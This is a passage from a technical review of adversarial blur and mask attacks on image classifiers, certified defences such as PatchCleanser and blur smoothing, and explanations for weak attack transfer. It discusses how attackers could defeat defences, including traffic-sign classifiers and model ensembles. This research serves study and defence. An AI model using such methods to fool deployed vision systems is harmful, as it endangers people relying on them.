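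Guo and colleagues call retraining a promising direction because it lowers ABBA's success further, from 31.4% to 22.9% on Inception-v3. But the same retraining raises the success of equal-weight blur from 15.2% to 26.4% on Inception-v3, and nearly triples it on Inception-ResNet-v2. An attacker who can choose between the two kinds of blur would switch to equal weights on Inception-v3 and succeed on at least 26.4% of the pictures. Retraining therefore lowers the success rate of the stronger blur on that model only from 31.4% to 26.4%. Training on a mixture of both kinds might do better.

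These tests also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the deblurring. DeblurGANv2 is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy could pass the gradient through it and choose a blur that still works after deblurring. Such an attacker would therefore succeed at least as often as the measured success rates after deblurring.

### Two masks and a proof

A certified defence proves that every attack in a stated set fails on a given picture, while a test can show this only for the attacks tried. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy under the worst attack in the set lies between certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy measured in tests of attacks from that set. Proofs cover only a narrow set of attacks, whereas tests can use any alteration the researchers think of.

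The best-known proof for masks comes from Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*. Their attacker knows the whole defence and may fill one square patch with any pattern, anywhere in the picture. The defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. The defence uses its own masks to cover the patch, so it needs a set of masks in which at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

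m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. A patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224 picture is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions along each side, s is 33 and m is 64, so 36 masks are enough and each covers about 8% of the picture.

PatchCleanser classifies the picture once with each mask in a set. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it checks each mask whose label differs from the majority. It keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and outputs the first mask's label if all the two-mask labels match it. If no mask passes this check, it outputs the majority label.

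The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose that it does, and an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask hides the patch, and under that mask the picture is the same as the clean one with the same mask, so the label is correct. PatchCleanser can't output a wrong label at any of its three exits:

- The masks can't all agree on a wrong label, because the one that hides the patch gives the correct label.
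- A minority mask with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is in the minority. It passes the second round, so PatchCleanser outputs its label and never falls back on the majority.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certifies 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% even on clean pictures, because most of them needed networks that process small windows of the picture. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes it as the leading certified patch defence for pictures with one label.

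The certificate is in effect a severe occlusion test, because the classifier has to be right under all 666 combinations of one or two masks, which can hide up to about 16% of the picture. Networks that misclassify pictures with black squares as crossword puzzles will do badly. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) therefore trains the classifier on occluded pictures to raise the certified accuracy.

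Certification also needs the correct label, so a new, unlabelled photograph can't be certified. The 62.1%, measured on labelled test pictures, estimates how often the defence is safe in use. The guarantee doesn't extend to STROKE, because a single mask can't hide strokes scattered over the whole picture. Xiang and colleagues show how to adapt the masks to other shapes and to two patches, but covering dozens of separate strokes would hide too much of the picture for a classifier to recognise it.

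### When the mask hides the speed limit

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certifies almost no German traffic signs if the classifier is trained in the ordinary way. The patch covers 2.4% of the picture, and each of the 36 masks covers 8% or 9%, depending on the picture's size. In their smaller network, the error rate is about 3% with one mask near the border, but 50% to 59% with any one of the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits.

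Their solution is to train on the defence's own masks. Each training picture gets a random pair of them, and half the time one of the two comes from the central 16 positions. The defence and the proof stay the same, so the guarantee still holds. The table gives percentages of 2,000 test pictures. The smaller network has 0.73 million weights and ResNet-50 has 23.6 million.

| | Clean, with PatchCleanser | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with PatchCleanser |
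|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, ordinary training | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Smaller network, mask-aware training | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware training | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

Certified accuracy rises by more than 50 percentage points for both networks, while accuracy on clean pictures falls by 0.6 and 2.4 points. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser lowers accuracy under attack because its masks cause more errors than they prevent.

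The worst possible patch would leave the mask-aware ResNet-50 with an accuracy between 60.0% and 85.7%. The true figure may be well below 85.7%, because the attack that produced that number was mild. It placed the patch at a random position and optimised it against the classifier without accounting for PatchCleanser. An attack on the complete defence would narrow the range.

It is less clear what the network uses when a mask hides the digits. Parts of the digits may remain visible around the mask's edges, and these would be a sound basis for the label. But if the mask hides everything that distinguishes 30 from 50, a correct answer must depend on some accidental clue, and we could then infer little from the certificate about signs on other roads. The number of speed-limit signs certified after the new training would help settle this, but Saxena and colleagues don't give it. They also trained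 each network only once and tested no printed patches.

These results don't conflict with those of Clarysse and colleagues, because the sign dataset has 26,640 training pictures and the masks are random rather than the worst ones for each picture.

### Smoothing with blur instead of noise

Randomised smoothing can also give a guarantee. *TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, extends it from noise to alterations such as blur. The defence blurs the input picture by random amounts and outputs the label the classifier gives most often. If the correct label leads by a wide enough margin, a limited amount of blur from an attacker can't change the result.

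Gaussian blur makes the argument fairly simple, because two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one whose variance is the sum of theirs. Suppose that the defence draws its extra variance from an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 (in squared pixels), and that the correct label gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%. An attacker who has already blurred the picture with variance α shifts every total upwards by α. The defence then never sees totals below α, which made up a share 1 − e^(−α/4) of the original draws. All the other totals become more frequent by the same factor. In the worst case, every lost draw was a vote for the correct label, which still wins if

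0.9 − (1 − e^(−α/4)) > 0.1.

This holds for α below about 6.4, or a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 2.5 pixels. In practice, the defence has to estimate the votes from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

The guarantee covers every strength of Gaussian blur in that range, but only if all pixels share the same kernel. It does not cover ABBA's motion blur. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network on its own, and that classifier has to recognise pictures blurrier than the ones it receives.

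### Proving something about the network itself

A third approach leaves the network unchanged and calculates whether any alteration in the set can change the label it assigns. This is difficult because most networks contain many ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit has two cases, so a hundred units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

*OccRob* (2023) does this for occlusion with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of equations and logical conditions. The conditions describe an occluded picture that the network mislabels. If no values satisfy them, that kind of occlusion cannot make the network mislabel that picture. Encoding the occlusion and the network directly produced problems too hard for the best solvers, so *OccRob* combines the two into an equivalent new network, which existing tools such as Marabou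 can check much more efficiently. Unlike PatchCleanser, this approach needs no extra masks when the model is in use.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, also put the alteration into an extra layer, in their case for blur. They describe the strength of the blur by a single number z between 0 and 1:

x′(z) = (1 − z) x + z (x blurred with a fixed kernel).

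In the example row, motion blur raised the third pixel from 0.10 to 0.37, so z = 0.5 gives about 0.23. Because x′ changes linearly with z, a simple layer in front of the network can compute x′ from z, leaving z as the only input. The verifier calculates the range of every unit's output over an interval of z. If these ranges are too wide to settle the question, it splits the interval and tries again.

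Brückner and Lomuscio tested this on small networks and on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights. For each of 50 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, they tried to prove that the ResNet-18 keeps the right label at every strength from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of these proofs succeeded.

| Kernel width | Box blur | Motion, 0° | Motion, 45° | Motion, 90° | Motion, 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
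| 3 pixels | 32 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 35 |
| 5 pixels | 22 | 30 | 26 | 34 | 23 |
| 7 pixels | 14 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 pixels | 10 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

For all the other pictures, the verifier found a blur that causes an error. It never ran out of time, so we know for each picture whether any blur in these families causes an error. Some of the errors may be excusable, since nine pixels is more than a quarter of the picture's width. If z can't exceed 0.2, the proof succeeds for 44 to 47 of the 50 pictures with every kernel in the table.

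These families include fewer blurs than they appear to. Setting z = 0.5 mixes the sharp and blurred images equally, which is different from the blur of a camera that moved half as far. A proof for the 9-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover the 5-pixel kernel, and each angle needs its own run.

### What happens when the set gets wider

An older method is meant to cover every blur kernel of a given size at once. It lets each new pixel take any value between the darkest and brightest pixels in its neighbourhood, independently of the other new pixels. This is close to ABBA's version with a free kernel for each pixel, so the allowed changes include some that look like noise. When Brückner and Lomuscio applied the method to the same ResNet-18, it certified none of the 50 pictures, even with kernels three pixels wide, and the verifier found a misclassified version of every one.

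In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often their verifier could prove a network safe as the allowed perturbations widened. With preset motion-blur kernels at 0°, it succeeded in 169 of 300 cases, or 56.3%. When the kernel's weights could vary more freely but all pixels still shared them, the share fell to 45.0%. Adding independent noise reduced it to 25.0%, or to 16.7% at a stronger setting. Most of the drop comes from the noise, but the freer kernels alone removed about a fifth of the proofs. They also found that some errors occur at angles between the preset ones, which a proof for fixed angles would miss.

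These proofs don't certify robustness to ABBA. It uses one kernel for the object and another for the background, so a proof for a single shared kernel doesn't apply. Allowing a free kernel for each pixel would include ABBA, but that set is too wide to certify. Brückner and Lomuscio's method could probably come closer to covering ABBA. If the two movements are fixed, ABBA's picture is a weighted sum of shifted copies, and an extra layer could compute it from the 30 weights. The verifier would then have to divide a space with about 30 dimensions instead of a single interval, which is much harder, and would need a separate run for each pair of movements.

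## Explanations for weak transfer, and the tests of them

PatchCleanser and the verifiers protect a single classifier against every attack in a defined set. Many blurred or masked images that fool one ordinary classifier do not fool another, even though neither has this protection. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most of the direct tests use additive noise, so they apply to blur and masks only by analogy.

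### Evidence in different places

Suppose a picture has four parts of equal size, and a model recognises the object if the visible parts give it more than 3.5 units of evidence. Model A gets 4, 1, 1 and 1 units from the four parts, and model B gets 1, 1, 1 and 4.

| | Evidence left for A | Evidence left for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 7 | 7 |
| Part one hidden | 3 (wrong) | 6 |
| Part four hidden | 6 | 3 (wrong) |
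| Parts two and three hidden | 5 | 5 |
| Parts one and four hidden | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |

The smallest mask that fools model A hides part one of the picture, but B can still classify the picture from the other parts. The smallest mask that fools B hides part four, and it fails on A for the same reason. Both models are vulnerable to a mask that covers a quarter of the picture, yet neither mask transfers. A mask that hides parts one and four fools both models, but it covers twice as much of the picture.

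If real masks transfer badly for this reason, they should transfer better between models that rely on the same parts, and a mask should need more area to fool two models than to fool one. STROKE's images transfer better between related convolutional networks than from those networks to transformers, which fits the first prediction. But related networks are also alike in many other ways that could explain this result.

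Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared the pixels that 15 models rely on. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they searched for a small set of pixels that lets a model keep its label when a constant value replaces all the others. These sets covered about 5% of the picture for EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion weights, and 23% to 25% for three Inception networks. To compare the positions of two sets, they used the Dice coefficient:

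2 × (number of shared pixels) / (pixels in one set + pixels in the other).

This measure of overlap is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical. It averaged only 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of five architectures.

The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. On correctly labelled pictures, EVA Giant's sets cover about 5.2% of the picture and Inception-v4's about 22.4%, so the coefficient would be only about 0.38 even if the smaller set always lay inside the larger one. The measured 0.14 means that roughly 37% of EVA Giant's pixels also belong to Inception-v4's set, compared with about 22% under random placement. This is not much more than chance, and some of the excess is expected because both sets usually lie on the object.

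These pixels are also not quite the ones an attacker needs to know about, because Kelly and colleagues looked for pixels that are enough on their own, whereas a mask has to hide pixels that the model can't do without. A model that gets 4, 4, 1 and 1 units from the four parts could recognise the object from part one alone, but hiding part one would still leave it with 6 units, which is more than enough. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found real cases of this. The convolutional network VGG could confidently classify about 80% of pictures from a fifth of their area, and the most thorough search found at least two separate such regions in about 18% of pictures.

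Other evidence suggests that different networks can use the same pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), one convolutional network selected 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture, and a network with a different architecture, trained on those pixels alone, reached an accuracy of 92% to 95%. However, a network can learn to use pixels that it would otherwise have ignored, and the positions of the selected pixels may themselves reveal the label.

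### Maps of the region that causes the error

The most direct test with blur is in the supplement by Guo and colleagues. For each adversarial image x′ and each of their four networks, they searched for a small, smooth region responsible for the error. They let M be 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, with values in between allowed, and minimised

f(M x′ + (1 − M) x) + 0.05 Σ M + 0.2 TV(M),

where x is the original picture, f is the network's score for the correct label, and TV(M) penalises rough edges. The search therefore restores as much of the original picture as it can while keeping the correct label's score low.

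The regions agreed more closely across the four networks for ABBA than for FGSM and MI-FGSM, and images with closer agreement tended to transfer better. We would expect this if transfer depends on models relying on the same parts of an image. But some of the correlation comes from how the regions are computed. If an image barely lowers the correct label's score on some network, the penalties shrink the region there to almost nothing. The regions for an image that fools only its source network will therefore tend to disagree, regardless of why it fails on the others.

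ABBA's images transferred better than MI-FGSM's in this test, which is also odd, because MI-FGSM had fooled the other networks more often in the main experiment. The difference may be because Guo and colleagues used another implementation of the noise attacks here.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023) noticed that heatmaps of the regions important to a classification differed between the source and target models. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, they changed the noise attack to try to make these heatmaps more alike. Their attack cuts the picture into four blocks, shuffles and rotates them, and averages the gradient over 20 such versions, so the noise depends less on one arrangement of the parts. It transferred better than five earlier attacks that also transform the picture. More similar heatmaps may be the reason, but averaging over many altered copies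 could also help by making the gradient steadier.

### Removing evidence and adding it

Noise may transfer more easily than masks because it can add misleading evidence. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers use faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. They called these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the picture can alter them. Networks trained on similar pictures may learn many of the same patterns, so noise that imitates another category's patterns could mislead several networks in the same way. Blur and plain masks mostly remove evidence, and a model with enough left will still give the right label.

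On this account, alterations that add patterns should keep more of their success on other models. ABBA's free kernels seem to fit this prediction. They can produce faint patterns in textured areas, and they keep much more of their success on other models than ordinary ABBA does.

Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation less well. Gaussian blur adds almost nothing to a picture, yet on images made against Inception-v3, it retains more of its success on other models than MI-FGSM does. The free kernels also fooled three noise-trained networks more than three times as often as MI-FGSM did. If both attacks worked through the same faint features, noise training should have weakened both. The free kernels may make larger changes than the noise does. Guo and colleagues could test this by capping each pixel's change at 16/255.

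If several models process an added pattern in the same way, they should also make the same mistake. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this for noise in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They made noise of up to 16/255 against an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried it on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, and on two transformers. OPS, the strongest attack, made these models give some wrong label 71.9% of the time. When OPS was used to produce a particular wrong label, they gave that label only 11.7% of the time, while ResNet-50 gave it every time. With PGD, another attack, they gave some wrong label 6.2% of the time and never gave the particular one chosen.

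Most of the transferred errors therefore don't seem to come from models recognising the same false object. The added pattern could still contribute by lowering the correct label's score, even if the pattern's own label doesn't rank first. Nobody seems to have compared the wrong labels that source and target models give to ABBA's or STROKE's images, though the comparison would need only the finished images.

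### Images that only just succeed

ABBA and STROKE both stop when the source model gives a wrong label, so many of their images fool that model only narrowly. Suppose the correct label's score starts 5.5 above the highest other score on both models, and each round of an attack lowers this margin by 1.0 on the source and 0.8 on the target. After six rounds, the source's margin is −0.5, so it gives a wrong label and the attack stops. The target's margin is still 0.7, so it gives the right label, but one more round would have fooled it too.

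If attacks transfer poorly mainly because they stop too early, letting them continue should greatly improve transfer. Guo and colleagues' learned blur mask fits this explanation, since it transfers poorly and appears to be a Gaussian blur trimmed to the minimum. But trimming also reduces the ordinary damage that blur does to an image, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Results from noise attacks mostly count against this explanation. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred only slightly better when it continued past the first error. MI-FGSM normally completes all its steps, yet for images made against Inception-v3 it retains no more of its success on other models than ABBA does. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD took ten steps and kept the image that produced the greatest error in the source model, ResNet-50. It fooled ResNet-50 every time but the other three models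 only 6.2% of the time, so the noise must have lowered their margins far less than ResNet-50's.

The camera experiment doesn't fit well either. Most of Inception-v3's mistakes persisted under the captured blur, even though ABBA stops when it fools this source network. If the computed blur had barely fooled the other three networks, the small differences between computed and captured blur could have restored their correct labels, but Inception-v3's mistakes should have been at least as easy to reverse.

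Extra rounds may matter more for blur than for noise, because enough blur will fool any model. An attacker could test this by letting ABBA continue past the first error under the same limits on the kernel and the movement. Applying each finished blur to a different picture would then show how much of any improvement comes from stronger blur in general.

### Fine detail, patches and picture size

Convolutional networks and transformers may also respond to different levels of detail. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) cites earlier work in which attention acted as a low-pass filter, keeping broad shapes, and convolution acted as a high-pass filter, keeping fine detail. Removing fine detail might therefore fool a convolutional network but leave a transformer with most of the information it uses.

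Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested how detail affects transfer, but only for noise. They described the noise as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG does for pictures, and let the attack use only some of them. In one setting, these were the broadest 128 by 128 patterns out of 299 by 299, or 18%. This broad noise transferred better to defended models than unrestricted noise did. A random selection of patterns did worse than the broad ones, so the benefit didn't come just from having fewer patterns to search. Between undefended models, however, broad noise transferred no better than unrestricted noise. Differences in how models use fine detail are therefore unlikely to be the general reason noise fails to transfer.

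These results don't carry over directly to blur. A lightly blurred picture looks smooth, but it differs from the original in the fine detail that the blur removed. Wide motion blur also alters broad shapes. This may be one reason ABBA did so well against a noise-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which Sharma and colleagues found to be about as vulnerable to broad noise as an ordinary model.

Jiang and colleagues also found differences in how networks combine the parts of a picture. They divided each picture into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that keep a network's confidence at 90% or more of its original level when the rest are blurred. They then removed patches from these groups and counted the smaller groups that still kept at least half the original confidence. The average count was 297 for ResNet-50 and 2,408 for the transformer DeiT-S. ResNet-50 thus loses confidence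 abruptly when one of its groups is incomplete, although it can often use another group instead. DeiT-S loses confidence more gradually.

The averages don't divide neatly between convolutional and attention-based networks, though. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-T averaged 5,360, while a version of the transformer DeiT-S that had learned from a convolutional network averaged only 468. Jiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales values inside a network. Batch normalisation, common in older convolutional networks, was associated with abrupt losses, and layer normalisation, common in transformers, with gradual ones.

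They also used one network to rank a picture's pixels by importance, then revealed the pixels in that order to another network. Older convolutional networks, transformers and ConvNeXt formed three groups, and networks responded best to rankings from their own group. This suggests that masks should transfer better within these groups than between them. But the test reveals important pixels instead of hiding them, so it has the same limitation as the comparison by Kelly and colleagues.

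A mask's effect on a transformer could also depend on where its strokes fall on the patch grid. A horizontal stroke 24 pixels long must cross at least two of ViT-B/16's 16-pixel-wide patches, and moving it a few pixels can change which patches it touches. The search on a convolutional network doesn't account for this grid. Shifting the image and its strokes together would show whether the grid matters, since the strokes would still cover the same parts of the object.

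Input size may matter for thin strokes too. When a picture is shrunk from 299 to 224 pixels across, a white stroke one pixel wide narrows to about 0.75 pixels, so its maximum brightness on a black background falls from 1 to about 0.75. A motion blur 15 pixels long shrinks to about 11 pixels but still covers the same fraction of the object. Resizing should therefore weaken strokes more than blur. But resizing can't explain ABBA's losses, because all four of its networks take 299-by-299-pixel pictures.

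### The same architecture with different training

If differences in architecture alone explained weak transfer, adversarial images would transfer easily between two models with the same architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this with an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust (adversarially trained) ResNet-50. They limited the noise to 4/255 and used 500 images that all the models classified correctly before the attack. The table gives PGD's success rates (%).

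| Source of the noise | Tried on the ordinary ResNet-50 | Tried on the robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.6 | 32.2 |

With PGD, only 0.4% of images transferred from the ordinary network to the robust one, and 5.6% in the opposite direction. The robust network's resistance partly explains the 0.4%, since PGD fools it on only 32.2% of the pictures even with its own gradients. Resistance explains little of the low 5.6% rate, because the ordinary network has almost none against noise of this size. The other six attacks reached at most 2.2% from the ordinary network to the robust one and 6.4% in the opposite direction.

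A shared architecture is therefore not enough for noise to transfer, and a difference in training can prevent transfer. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of architecture when training is similar. In the next study, noise transfers well between several pairs of models from the same family.

We don't know whether blur or strokes would give the same result. STROKE fools both ordinary and robust ResNet-50s almost every time when it runs a new search on each. Testing the images made for one network on the other would be a simple way to separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

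### Robust models as sources

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary versions of 36 architectures with versions trained to resist noise. The main transfer test used both versions of four small architectures as sources and of eight larger ones as targets. They made noise of up to 16/255 with MIG, an attack that averages gradients over 20 brightness levels between a black picture and the real one. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of the target models, so a lower number means better transfer.

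| Source of the noise | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Noise from robust sources did more damage to both kinds of target, and the difference was much larger for robust targets. The large robust models label only about 59% to 69% of unaltered pictures correctly, so noise from ordinary sources probably lowered their accuracy by less than 20 percentage points, and noise from robust sources by about 50.

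Awad and colleagues attribute this to what the models learn. On a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Noise made against a robust model would then attack features that most models use. This is a version of the idea that attacks transfer better between models that rely on the same parts of a picture. It also fits the exceptions they found among ordinary models, such as the good transfer from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, two models that produced similar maps. But the maps are only examples, and a correlation across many pictures would be better evidence.

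Wang, Zheng and colleagues are more sceptical of results with such strong noise. They also found that noise made against a robust model can transfer very well at 16/255. PGD noise from a robust Swin-B fooled three ordinary models on 68% to 79% of the pictures. But they suspect that noise this strong partly just spoils the picture, so that models fail for different reasons. The same objection applies to strong blur.

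The limit on the noise seems to matter. Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet and found that ordinary sources worked better against ordinary targets, the opposite of what Awad and colleagues found at 16/255. Awad and colleagues also trained their robust models on noise of only 2/255, an eighth of the strength used in their transfer test, so their results don't show that robust models fail against one another's noise within the range they were trained on.

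At 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues still found some transfer between robust models with different architectures. The success rates were only 1.4% to 13.6%, but these were about a tenth to a third of the rates PGD achieved with the target's own gradients. Between ordinary models, PGD noise from ResNet-50 succeeded on 1.4% to 3.6% of the pictures, although such models have little resistance to direct attack. Robust training thus seems to give models more similar vulnerabilities, even if it makes each model harder to fool.

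For masks, this suggests computing the positions on a robust model, which may rely more on the main parts of the object. But STROKE needs fewer than half as many rounds on robust ResNet-50s as on the ordinary one, so a fair comparison of robust and ordinary source models would have to use the same number of strokes for both.

### A theorem about shared perturbations

There is also a mathematical argument that accurate classifiers must share some adversarial changes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator g produces every picture from a list z of d independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt, so a small L means the picture changes slowly as z moves.

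They consider two classifiers that disagree on at most a share ρ of the pictures. They also assume that no category is too common: the share of pictures that the first classifier puts in any one category, plus ρ, is at most one half. For a randomly generated picture, the probability that a single added pattern of norm η or less changes both classifiers' labels is then at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2) − 2ρ.

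With ρ = 0.02 and η = 2L, this is 1 − 0.17 − 0.04, or 79%.

The proof uses the fact that, under a normal distribution, nearly all random lists lie within a few units of any set that contains at least half of the probability, however many dimensions there are. Suppose both classifiers label a picture "cat". The lists whose pictures neither classifier would label "cat" make up at least half of the probability, so one of them is probably close to the picture's own list. That list produces a nearby picture on which both labels have changed, and the difference between the two pictures is the shared pattern.

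Fawzi and colleagues prove that a pattern that fools both classifiers exists, but not that an attack on one classifier will find it. In most pictures, some patterns may fool both classifiers while many more fool only one. Following the first classifier's gradient does not favor the patterns that fool both, so the theorem is compatible with the near-zero transfer between the two ResNet-50s.

This result guarantees even less about blur and masks. The shared pattern is the difference between two generated pictures, and it can be any pattern within the norm limit. A blur can only average existing pixels, and a mask can only change the pixels it covers, so both may be unable to reproduce the pattern. The second picture might also show a different kind of object, in which case the classifiers should change their labels. The pattern also need not be faint. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures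 so that their average norm is about √d, so with d = 100 and L = 1, a pattern of norm 2 has a fifth of the norm of a typical picture.

The condition that the classifiers rarely disagree is also hard to meet. If two ImageNet networks give different labels to a quarter of the pictures, the term 2ρ is 0.5, and the guarantee can't exceed 50% however large the pattern is. The paper's experiments measure how much change it takes to fool single classifiers, and don't test transfer.

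### Several models working together

A failed transfer shows only that one particular image doesn't fool the second model. A new search may easily find another image that does, as STROKE's results illustrate.

Weak transfer can help a defender who runs several models on the same picture. Suppose an attack fools model A on 90% of the pictures and model B on 20%. A system that answers only when the two models agree can be wrong on at most 20%, and on fewer if the models make different mistakes. But it would refuse to answer on at least 70%, because the attack fools only model A on those pictures. This may be acceptable for sorting photographs, where a person can check the rest, but a car has to respond to a road sign immediately.

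The protection is much weaker if the attacker knows there are several models. In the toy case, add a model C that gets 1, 4, 1 and 1 units from the four parts, and let the three models vote. Hiding any single part cannot change the majority. Hiding parts one and four fools A and B, which outvote C if they give the same wrong label. The attacker has to cover half the picture instead of a quarter, so the vote makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. An attacker with gradient or query access can include all three models in the search from the start.

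Guo and colleagues tested ABBA on one real defence of this kind, an entry from the 2017 NeurIPS competition that combines four noise-trained networks and shifts, rotates and compresses each picture. Blur made against an ordinary Inception-v3 fooled the defence on 38.5% of the pictures, only slightly less than the 41.2% for a single noise-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. Combining four networks with similar training apparently adds little protection against a blur that none of them was trained to handle. The free kernels fooled the defence on 65.7% of the pictures. ABBA had no access to the four networks, so an attack aimed at them directly should do better.

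Switching between defences at random has a similar weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, programs that clean a picture before it reaches the classifier, each paired with the same ordinary ResNet-50. Noise limited to 4/255 and made through a ninth purifier fooled these systems 80.4% of the time on average, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which purifier the system had picked. The shared classifier probably helps the attacker, although noise made through weak purifiers transferred poorly to the strongest ones even with the same classifier.

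A group of models offers the least protection against changes that don't depend on any particular model. At least a third of the defocused pictures in ImageNet-C must fool both ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so even a perfect way of combining their labels would fail on those. Low transfer of ABBA or STROKE images between a group's members is therefore a poor measure of the group's safety. A better test would attack the whole group at once and compare the blur strength or coverage needed to fool it with that needed to fool its best single member.
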